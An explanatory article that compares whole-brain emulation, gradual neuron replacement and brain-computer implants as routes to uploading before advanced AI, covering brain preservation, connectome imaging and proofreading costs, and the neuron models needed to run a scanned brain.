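# Whether humans could upload their minds or replace brain tissue with artificial neurons before advanced AI exists

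## Three routes and what each would need

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer, so that the person, with their memories and character, continues in the machine. Nobody has uploaded a human or any other mammal. Two related proposals start from the living brain and keep it working. In gradual replacement, surgeons or very small machines would replace brain tissue with artificial parts, a few at a time, until little or none of the original remained. The other proposal is an implant that would connect the brain to an AI system.

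The worry that AI will arrive before uploading is nearly as old as the technical proposals. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), that a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. He wanted humans to take part. He judged genetic engineering inadequate because the improved humans would presumably still consist of protein and slow neurons, which left moving the mind into a machine. He assumes that the machines are coming and says little about whether a person could make the move before they arrive.

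### The brain in outline

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. That signal is a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The axon meets other cells at synapses, which usually have a tiny gap that the spike cannot cross. Instead, the spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and makes the receiving cell either more or less likely to fire a spike of its own.

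Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with use, sometimes for seconds and sometimes for years. New synapses also grow and old ones disappear. Most neuroscientists think that long-term memory depends on this capacity for change, which is called plasticity. Glia and neuromodulators also matter for any attempt to copy a brain. Glia are brain cells other than neurons, and they feed and support the neurons, among other things. Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons respond, often across whole populations of them.

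*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons in 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. About 69 billion of these are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back that takes up only a tenth of the volume, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. The brain uses roughly 20 watts. Synapse counts are less certain. The best estimate covers only the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, and is 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, or about ten thousand for every cortical neuron. Estimates for the entire brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, though the low end is hard to reconcile with the neocortex figure. For most purposes, it is enough to know that the brain has more than a hundred trillion synapses, each with its own strength.

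### Scanning a brain and running it

The first route is whole-brain emulation. Ralph Merkle carefully analyzed it early on, in a 1989 technical report, but the document that defined the field was Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It divides the task into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and running the resulting model.

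In rough outline, technicians would preserve a brain with chemicals or by freezing, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice and mark the synapses, producing a connectome, a map of all the neurons and their connections. Modellers would then write an equation for each neuron and synapse and set its parameters, such as how strong a synapse is or how fast a cell recovers after firing. Finally, a computer would run the equations together, with a simulated body and surroundings to supply sensation and receive commands.

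Zanichelli and colleagues add a step at the start of this sequence, which is to record activity from living brains. A wiring map shows which neurons connect to each other but leaves open much of how each cell behaves. Modellers therefore need recordings to set the model's parameters and then to check the result. To upload a person, they would have to make these recordings before the scan, since the scan destroys the brain.

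Emulating a brain would be more feasible if, as Sandberg and Bostrom argued, nobody has to understand how it produces thought. They hypothesised that a model would produce intelligence as brain tissue does if its builders knew the brain's parts, their arrangement, and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. They did allow that builders would need some understanding to tell which data matter and to test the result.

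### Replacing a brain while it works

The second route has a longer history. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal suggested that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one need not break the continuity of consciousness. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* summarises Moravec's surgical version, in which the patient is awake while a robot surgeon reaches into the skull with a manipulator that branches into billions of nanometre-scale fingers. The fingers expose a layer of cells and measure its electrical and chemical activity. A computer works out what those cells are doing and configures a simulation to do the same. The fingers then remove the cells, connect the tissue beneath to the simulation, and go on to the next layer, until the skull is empty.

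The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a cell-by-cell variant that he calls nanotransfer. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns how the neuron behaves and what it connects to, takes its place, and moves on to another. The processing might go by radio to an outside computer, or silicon circuits might replace the cells, leaving the person with an artificial brain in their head. A more biological variant would use newly grown tissue.

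Gradual replacement attracts people because the person continues throughout, but the engineering is hard. Each new part has to match the old one while the cells around it go on living and changing, and it has to connect to them at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it an unlikely first form of emulation for this reason, and pointed out that anyone with such tools could use them to take a brain apart and scan it instead.

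### Connecting a brain to AI

The third route uses a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. A surgeon places electrodes in or on the cortex, where they pick up spikes from nearby neurons. Software then translates the pattern of spikes into an output, such as cursor movement. Joining a person to an AI system would also require stimulating neurons so that the person perceives the AI's output or experiences it as thought.

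Moravec also imagined a version of this, in which a computer placed in the path of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves, would learn the signals passing through and then begin to add its own. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, later made merging with AI a public aim, reasoning that people joined to AI would not be left behind by it. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, or one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

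This route may not belong with the other two, because the implant copies nothing and the biological brain still ages and dies. Some people have suggested that so much of a person might end up in the external software that the brain became dispensable. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom replied that this would be a transition to something posthuman, not an emulation, and that its feasibility was "ill-defined given current knowledge". More electrodes will not solve the problem they had in mind, which is that nobody has specified what would count as success.

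### Simulation and emulation

A program that behaves like a person isn't necessarily a copy of that person, and much confusion about uploading comes from assuming it is. Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, call a model a *simulation* if it matches a system's outputs, whether or not it reproduces the inner workings that cause them. An *emulation* reproduces those workings at some chosen level of detail, so it behaves as the original does for the same reasons.

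Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. A great many different brains could have written the same diary, so the text can't determine which one did.

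Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a recording of a person's whole life would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is far too little to specify a brain, which has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, each with its own strength and its own place in a matrix of some 10²² possible connections. Chalmers is more hopeful. Human brains resemble one another, which narrows the possibilities, and he thinks a superintelligent AI might reconstruct something close to the original from videos, writings and brain images. Even if he is right, this route would require very advanced AI first, and it would offer no way to recover a memory that left no trace in the records.

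Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction mathematically. Suppose a brain with state $x(t)$ and inputs $I$ changes according to $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$ and produces outputs $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system, with state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, stays near it, and gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same as $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

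No model could reproduce a brain's activity exactly over time, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which the smallest initial difference grows until the two courses of activity are completely different. But brains are noisy, and a person would still be the same person if their neurons had fired slightly differently this morning. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation follows a course the original brain might have taken.

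The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" contains the largest assumption, which is that the brain has a level, somewhere between atoms and whole regions, that can be simulated without reproducing the finer detail beneath it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it: an emulator of an old computer reproduces the logic operations and ignores the currents in the wires, because the logic does not depend on the fine behaviour of the currents. In an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop, most participants placed the brain's cut-off between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track ion channels and chemical concentrations inside the cell. If no such level exists, whole-brain emulation is infeasible, and only experiments can determine whether one does.

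Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on the accuracy of their wiring, the share of neurons they include, and how well they handle cell types, plasticity, neuromodulation, timing and the internal detail of neurons. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the neurons. A model that meets their minimum is a candidate for emulation, but its faithfulness is measured separately. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons lists similar necessary components and notes that no existing model contains all of them.

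### Whose brain?

An emulation of a human brain need not reproduce a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a *species-generic* emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as humans do. They rank an *individual* emulation as a higher level of success because it resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. For an emulated pet, they propose that the owner should be able to recognise the animal. Only an individual emulation, which preserves personality, could count as uploading.

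Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals to get enough coverage. His estimates of the cost and date of a human emulation leave out memories and personal character, and he places the transfer of a whole identity further up what he calls the speculation ladder. Such a forecast is at best about a stage on the way to uploading, though readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of uploading itself.

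The generic version is easier because researchers can pool data from many brains. If one specimen has a damaged region, another can fill the gap, and if nobody can record a whole brain at once, many partial recordings may be enough. Someone who wants to upload a particular person has only one brain to work from and can scan it once. This difference might shrink if researchers learn to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules alone, because a good enough scan of one brain would then capture most of what is individual about it. Nobody has shown this for a human or mouse brain.

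### What counts as advanced AI

Here "advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people in most cognitive work. Many writers define it differently, and whether AI or the brain technologies come first depends on the definition. If holding a conversation or passing professional exams is enough, advanced AI already exists and came first. Stricter definitions require AI to outdo every human expert, or to do physical work such as surgery and laboratory preparation as well. AI would take longer to meet these definitions, which gives the brain technologies more time, though AI that capable might also do much of the research they need.

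The definition of advanced AI also has to exclude emulations. A human emulation that could do an office job would be a computer program that does cognitive work as well as a skilled person, so it would count as advanced AI as soon as it ran. The comparison only makes sense with AI that engineers build by other means.

The human side of the comparison also needs a careful definition, because a generic emulation, an uploaded person and a useful implant differ greatly in difficulty. Comparing the loosest definition of one side with the strictest definition of the other can produce almost any answer.

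### Conditions for each route

Some of the conditions are technical, and two are philosophical. Chalmers distinguishes the question of whether the resulting system would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person, since a conscious upload could still be a new person.

| Condition | Scan and emulate | Gradual replacement | Implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A synapse-level map of one person's entire brain, with enough molecular detail to show how its cells behave | The behaviour and connections of every part before its removal | Signals from enough neurons to carry thought in both directions |
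| Parameters | Values for every neuron and synapse, and the plasticity rules that change them | The same, adjusted to living neighbours that keep changing | Software that learns each person's neural code and keeps up as it drifts |
| Hardware | A very large computer, plus a simulated or robotic body | Artificial neurons that fit into tissue, handle its chemistry and last for decades | Durable electrodes that can read and write, and an AI system worth joining |
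| Surgery | Preservation of the brain at or near death | A vast number of replacements in a working brain | An operation safe enough for healthy people |
| Consciousness | Has to arise in a computer | Has to survive every replacement | Already present in the living brain; in question only for the external part |
| Identity | The emulation has to be the same person and not a copy | The person has to persist through all the intermediate stages | Secure while the brain lives; in question if the external part is to outlast it |

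## Preserving and imaging a human brain

Every method that can resolve single synapses throughout a piece of brain works only on dead tissue, so a person's brain can be mapped at that detail only after they die. Laboratories have already preserved, imaged and mapped whole fruit fly brains, but the largest piece of human brain they have imaged in similar detail is less than a millionth of the whole.

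### Fixing and storing the brain

Brain tissue starts to break down when blood stops flowing. Technicians can halt this by washing the blood out of the vessels and pumping in an aldehyde such as formaldehyde, which links proteins together and holds the cells' structure in place. Long-term storage also requires deep cold, but water forms crystals that tear cells when it freezes. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published a method called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which addresses both problems. Technicians first fix the brain with aldehyde, then replace much of its water with a cryoprotectant, a chemical that keeps ice from forming, before cooling it. Nobody knows how to revive tissue after this treatment, so the method is suitable only for brains that are meant to be imaged.

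The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* shows electron microscope pictures of a pig brain that McIntyre preserved in this way and entered for the foundation's prize. Entrants had to preserve the synaptic connections of a whole large mammal brain so that they could last more than a century. Nobody can yet image an entire pig brain at electron microscope resolution, so any assessment of how well it was preserved has to rely on samples. A sample can show that synapses and membranes look intact. It is harder to establish that every long axon survives unbroken from one side of the brain to the other, and an emulation would depend on this.

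In 2026 Nectome, a company in Vancouver, Washington, reported a version of the method for people who have just died. The team adapted the timing and the pumping of fluids for use after physician-assisted death, in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed (Future Timeline, 2026). In the pig experiment, the team started ten minutes after death and cooled the brain to −32 °C, according to Shafaq News' *تجربة طبية تنجح بحفظ بنية الدماغ بعد "الموت*. A newspaper story quoted in the blog post *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026) puts the limit on this delay at about 14 minutes after the heart stops, because clotting then keeps fluid from flowing back through the vessels.

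Few people die with a team ready to start within 14 minutes unless they have planned the time of their death. Nectome wants to offer the procedure to terminally ill people in Oregon, where assisted dying is legal. Shafaq News cites sceptics, including the University of Birmingham biologist João Pedro de Magalhães, who see the procedure as a way of preserving tissue for research and doubt that it leads to immortality.

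Brains preserved under worse conditions show more damage, though some structure survives. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, which discusses a 2026 preprint, describes a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died and was then kept cold for three hours. Technicians filled its vessels with a cryoprotectant called M22 and stored samples of the cortex in liquid nitrogen for four years. When researchers warmed some of the samples directly into fixative, the tissue was severely shrunken but had no obvious ice damage, and the researchers could identify synapses and some membranes that seemed intact. Identifying synapses is a much easier test of preservation than tracing the axons between them.

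Cryoprotectant can also soak slowly into a fixed brain. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* used CT scans to track it through whole human brains and found that it took about ten months to spread evenly. Tissue frozen too early had apparent ice damage in the white matter, which contains the brain's long-distance wiring. After a longer soak, the cells' structure looked preserved under both light and electron microscopes.

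McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, asked 22 people who work on long-term preservation how long the brain's wiring lasts after cardiac arrest. They estimated when it would become impossible, even with much better technology, to trace 95 percent of synapses back to their cells in a brain cooled from outside. Most answers put the point at which this became as likely as not between three hours and five days. This is compatible with the 14-minute limit, because the question told respondents to ignore the difficulty of getting chemicals into the brain, and a brain may keep its structure for hours after its vessels can no longer deliver the chemicals needed to preserve it.

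In the same survey, 17 of 21 respondents said they would accept traceable connections, checked in enough samples, as good evidence that most long-term memories and the information critical for identity had survived. The other four would accept no physical marker. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists, but respondents still ranked poor preservation, even under ideal conditions, among the most likely ways for current practice to fail.

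### Electron microscopy

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, the gap inside it is 20 to 30, and the thinnest axons measure about 50. To follow structures this small, researchers need voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. An ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes have more than enough resolution, and nearly all existing synapse-level maps were made with them.

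Electrons do not travel far through tissue, however. In one type of microscope, the beam passes through sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, which technicians have to cut, collect and keep in order. In another, the beam scans the surface of a block, and a diamond knife or an ion beam then removes a thin layer to expose the next surface. Even small brains have to be cut into pieces first. Zanichelli and colleagues report that slabs about a millimetre thick work well, but that larger brains are harder to cut cleanly.

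The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but stoppages and sample changes reduce the sustained rate to 100 to 200 million. An advanced instrument costs $0.5 million to $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. Only a handful of facilities have several.

The greyscale images show membranes and synapses very well but reveal little about the molecules present, which affect how strongly a synapse acts. Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between some cells, are also hard to find in the images.

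### Expansion microscopy and X-rays

Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, enlarges the tissue so that a simpler microscope can image it. Technicians soak a fixed section in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, loosen the tissue so that it can stretch, and add water. The gel swells, moving the molecules anchored to it farther apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. Repeating the process expands the tissue further. A twentyfold expansion puts two points that were 20 nanometres apart 400 nanometres apart, which a light microscope can resolve.

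LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, uses this approach to trace every neuron in a volume. With a standard light microscope, it achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth in samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus. Its reconstructions were about as accurate as those from electron microscopy. Fluorescent labels marked chosen proteins in the same images, so the team could tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and see gap junctions.

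LICONN's weak point is its speed. It recorded about 17 million voxels a second and needed 6.5 hours for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to the microscope. The tissue preparation doesn't require that particular instrument, so they suggest pairing the preparation with faster optics. Light microscopes built for speed have already imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but too coarsely to trace every neuron. Large samples also tend to swell unevenly, which distorts the wiring. Volume grows with the cube of the expansion, so expanding a 1.2-litre human brain twentyfold in each dimension would produce nearly 10,000 litres of gel, which technicians would have to process in a very large number of pieces.

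X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so imaging with them would avoid much of the slicing. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (accelerators that produce intense X-rays), aims to image a whole human brain and has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. A single beamline running at that speed without a break would finish a human brain in a little over two years. But the target resolution is 300 nanometres, which is fine enough to show cells and long fibres but too coarse to show individual synapses. Other groups have resolved single synapses with X-rays in specialised laboratory conditions, but far too slowly to image a whole brain.

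### Tracing and proofreading

Once the images exist, software aligns them and decides which voxels belong to which neuron. It makes two kinds of error. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins two neurons into one. Rare errors do a lot of damage because axons are so long. If each image carries a small independent chance $p$ of an error, the chance of following an axon correctly through $n$ images is

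$$P = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

An axon that runs for one millimetre across sections 20 nanometres thick passes through 50,000 of them. If software made an average of one error per 50,000 sections, it would trace the whole axon correctly only 37 percent of the time. Some axons in a human brain run for many centimetres. To have a 90 percent chance of tracing ten centimetres correctly, the software could make only about one error per 50 million sections. These figures are rough because they assume errors are independent, while real errors cluster around damaged or missing sections. But because errors accumulate with distance, automatic tracing can look nearly perfect in a small block and still produce a useless map of a large brain.

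Proofreaders find and fix these errors by hand. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron. At $10 an hour for outsourced labour, proofreading the mouse neuron costs at least $400. Proofreading has accounted for more than 95 percent of the cost of mapping projects that use electron microscopy, so the most valuable improvements are those that reduce the cost of proofreading.

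PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025, proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron. A second model, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, then judges whether each result has the shape of a real neuron. The preprint reports an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. Because this figure comes from high-quality images, Zanichelli and colleagues call it a step-change if other researchers can confirm it on other datasets. The system can only work with what the microscope recorded, so it cannot restore a lost section.

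Protein barcodes might get round that problem. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to carry genes for a set of marker proteins into neurons, so that each cell makes a random combination. After the animal's death, antibodies reveal the combination along all the cell's branches, and software can match two fragments across a gap by their codes. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible codes. In a human brain, some 2,500 neurons would share each one. That may be tolerable. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million of 80 billion neurons would share a code with a cell they connect to, and their positions would distinguish many of those cells from their partners.

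Delivering the genes is a much bigger obstacle. A good virus injected into the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so anyone who wanted a barcoded scan of their own brain would need gene delivery to almost every neuron before they died. This makes barcodes more promising for mapping mice than for uploading people.

### The maps so far

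| Animal | Tissue imaged | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Whole nervous system, in about ten animals | About 300 | Complete |
| Adult fruit fly | Whole brain | About 140,000 | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain, several times | About 70,000 recorded in one fish | Under way in 2025 |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain | About 120,000 | About 2 percent of neurons |
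| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | About 16,000 | 104 neurons in the first release |

It took nearly 40 years to go from mapping the worm's brain to mapping the fly's, which is the size of a poppy seed. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, hundreds of scientists worked on the fly map for six years, with help from AI tools and a worldwide community of volunteers and other proofreaders. Researchers have since built models based on the map.

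A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google Research recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The team was still proofreading the map when Schons wrote about it, and hoped to have the full version in 2026.

The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a consortium that recorded both activity and structure in the same animal. Software detected 523 million synapses in its cubic millimetre, but people had fully corrected only about 1,700 neurons by 2025. The human sample, which Shapson-Coe and colleagues published in 2024, came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. It contained about 150 million synapses and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would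 take 300 billion hours. Many neurons in these two samples have axons that extend beyond the cubic millimetre, so their connections would be incomplete even after perfect proofreading.

Estimates of when a complete map of the mouse brain will be finished vary. When the US National Institutes of Health launched its mouse mapping programme in 2023, it aimed to scan about a thirtieth of the brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The McGovern Institute expects the complete map to take another 10 to 15 years. Schons thinks expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER could produce one in about five years. His estimate depends on methods that have worked in small samples also working in a whole brain, and on someone funding the project.

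### Scaling up to a human brain

The mouse provides a starting point for calculating what a human scan would take. At 10 nanometres, the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain contain $5 \times 10^{17}$ voxels. A 91-beam electron microscope that sustains 200 million voxels a second would need

$$\frac{5\times10^{17}}{2\times10^{8}} = 2.5\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 80\ \text{years},$$

or four years for twenty machines. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 machine-years. To finish in five years, a project would need 38,000 of the machines. At the prices above, buying and maintaining them would cost somewhere between $38 billion and $760 billion. LICONN's microscope is slower still. At its demonstrated speed it would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years, though with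 much cheaper instruments.

The volume of data is less of a problem than it sounds. A human brain imaged at this resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with a world storage capacity of around 16 zettabytes in 2025. But compression has already reduced such images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons, which would bring the total to about 20 exabytes. A one-year scan would produce about 5 terabits a second after compression, and Google has reported a network capacity of 13,000 terabits a second inside a data centre.

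Proofreading has made up most of the estimated cost so far. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. PATHFINDER considerably reduces the proofreading needed. If its figure of 67,200 cubic micrometres is the volume that one person can correct in an hour, a mouse brain would need about 7.4 million hours of proofreading, or $74 million at $10 an hour. That interpretation fits the Wellcome estimate, since 84 times $74 million is $6.2 billion. On the same assumptions, proofreading a human brain would still take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. A million people working full time would need about nine years.

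The price of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 for small animals. For rodents, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that for a map to cost roughly a billion dollars, the full price per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. The price has fallen 165-fold in almost four decades, and the human target requires another 10,000-fold drop even from the small-animal price, which would take about 70 more years at the historical average rate. An advance like PATHFINDER could shorten this a great deal, but preparation and imaging would also have to be cheap.

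Published estimates of the cost of scanning a human brain range from about $4 billion to $100 billion. The table compares them with the current price and the target.

| Basis | Total for a human brain | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per neuron, the recent price for small animals | $8.6 trillion | Human neurons are as easy to trace as a fly's |
| Schons, first human map | About $100 billion | A mouse project scaled up 1,000 times at current equipment prices, with proofreading almost fully automated |
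| Schons, later human maps | Tens of billions | The microscopes already exist |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | About $4 billion | 16,000 light microscopes at up to $250,000 each, running for a year |
| $0.01 per neuron | About $1 billion | A target for affordability |

The $4 billion estimate is low because it covers little beyond microscopes and assumes instruments that record voxels 56 times as fast as LICONN's did. Such instruments exist, but nobody has made them work at the resolution that tracing requires. Each extra round of staining for more proteins would add to the imaging time. The $100 billion estimate covers a whole project, including tissue processing, storage and computing. It may still be too low, because Schons multiplies the mouse cost by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons, but imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain is 2,400 times as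 large as a mouse's. Both estimates leave out most of the cost of proofreading, which would still be significant at PATHFINDER's reported speed.

### Scanning a living brain

A scan that left the person alive would avoid the need to preserve the brain, but each imaging method has a physical limit. Because light scatters in tissue, microscopes can make out individual cells in a living mouse only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and a human brain is about 140 millimetres wide. Expansion microscopy overcomes the limits of light microscopes by swelling and chemically breaking down the tissue, which a living brain could not survive.

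Magnetic resonance imaging can scan the whole brain, but its signal comes from the hydrogen nuclei inside each voxel. Shrinking a voxel from a tenth of a millimetre, already very fine for a scan of a living person, to 10 nanometres cuts its volume and its signal by a factor of $10^{12}$. The signal-to-noise ratio improves only with the square root of scanning time, so making up the loss would take $10^{24}$ times as long. X-rays penetrate tissue well and have short enough wavelengths, but radiation damage limits their resolution because finer detail requires a higher dose. The doses needed to see synapses can destroy even carefully prepared samples, and a living person could not tolerate them.

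Instruments placed inside the brain would avoid the problem of distance. But electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and they detect the activity of nearby cells without showing how those cells are wired. Zanichelli and colleagues mention neural dust, a proposal to scatter tiny sensors through the brain, only as a speculative way to record from a whole mouse brain. They expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible.

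A living brain's wiring would keep changing during a slow scan. If the scan took a year, the first region would have changed by the time the instruments reached the last, and the finished map would combine connections that never existed at the same time.

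## What a wiring diagram leaves out

A complete, error-free map of a person's brain would not be enough to run that brain on a computer. That would also require knowing how strongly each connection acts, how each cell responds to its inputs, and how both change with experience. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, told the McGovern Institute that this problem already exists for the worm *C. elegans*, because nobody has managed to reproduce its brain activity in a computer even though its wiring is well established.

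### Equations for a neuron

One of the simplest models of a neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire. It treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = -(u-u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t).$$

Here $u$ is the voltage across the membrane, $u_{\text{rest}}$ is the value $u$ settles at without input, $I$ is the incoming current and $R$ is the membrane's resistance. The time constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When $u$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, the model registers a spike and returns $u$ to a reset value.

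The current into neuron $i$ comes from the other neurons:

$$I_i(t) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t),$$

where $s_j(t)$ is the brief pulse that follows each spike of neuron $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$. A connectome shows which of the $w_{ij}$ are zero. Their values, and every other constant in the two equations, have to come from elsewhere.

Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts and has a threshold of −50, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 100 megohms. A steady current of 0.25 nanoamperes makes $RI$ equal to 25 millivolts, so the voltage climbs towards −45. It crosses the threshold after

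$$t = \tau \ln\frac{RI}{RI-(\theta-u_{\text{rest}})} = 20\ln\frac{25}{25-20} \approx 32\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

If the voltage then resets to −70, the neuron fires about 31 times a second. But if the current is 20 percent weaker, $RI$ is only 20 millivolts, so the voltage approaches −50 without ever reaching it and the neuron never fires.

*Targeting operational regimes of interest in recurrent neural networks* calls this model a useful description of cortical neurons, both in living animals and in the dish. It leaves out the cell's shape and its ion channels, the pores in the membrane that let charged atoms through. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled these channels in 1952, using measurements from the giant axon of the squid. Later modellers divided the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage. For compartment $k$,

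$$C_k\frac{dV_k}{dt} = -\bar g_{\text{Na}}m^3h(V_k-E_{\text{Na}}) - \bar g_{\text{K}}n^4(V_k-E_{\text{K}}) - g_{\text{L}}(V_k-E_{\text{L}}) + \sum_j g_{kj}(V_j-V_k) + I_k.$$

The first three terms on the right are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each $\bar g$ is the conductance with every channel of that kind open, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current changes direction. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how far the channels' gates have opened. Each has its own voltage-dependent equation. The sum is the current flowing in from neighbouring compartments, $C_k$ is the compartment's capacity to store charge, and $I_k$ is the input from synapses.

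In this model the channels produce each spike, so its shape and threshold can vary as they do in real cells. The compartments also let the model represent dendritic computation, in which a branch can produce a local spike, or respond strongly only when several inputs arrive together, before anything reaches the cell body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, although some models use thousands and need far more computing power.

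A good scan would help with some of these constants, since the surface area of a branch gives a fair estimate of $C_k$ and its thickness helps determine $g_{kj}$. But the membrane conductances and the speeds of the gates depend on which channel proteins are in the membrane and how densely they are packed, and an electron microscope image does not show this. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters. At 10,000 per neuron, a model of a human brain would need almost $10^{15}$ values.

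### What the images do not show

Synaptic strength is the most encouraging case. In 2021 Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength, so modellers could estimate many of the weights $w_{ij}$ from images. But the study covered one area of mouse cortex, and strength is only part of a synapse's behaviour. Researchers have so far had to record from connected pairs of cells to measure the chance that a spike releases any transmitter and how this chance changes over a rapid series of spikes.

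Whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell depends on its transmitter and receptors. LICONN's fluorescent labels already distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, but finer differences also matter. The NMDA receptor, for example, passes much more current when the receiving cell is already partly excited, so two excitatory synapses of the same size can have different effects if they contain different receptors.

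A wiring diagram also leaves out a neuron's ion channels, which affect how the whole cell fires. Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model, only slightly more complex than integrate-and-fire, has four adjustable parameters, and changing them is enough to turn steady firing into bursts. Two neurons with the same shape, connected to the same cells, could differ in this way without a plain wiring map showing it.

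Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, span a space of about 2 nanometres, much smaller than the 10-nanometre voxels of a typical scan. The first worm map included about 600 of them alongside 5,000 chemical synapses, but later maps have often missed some.

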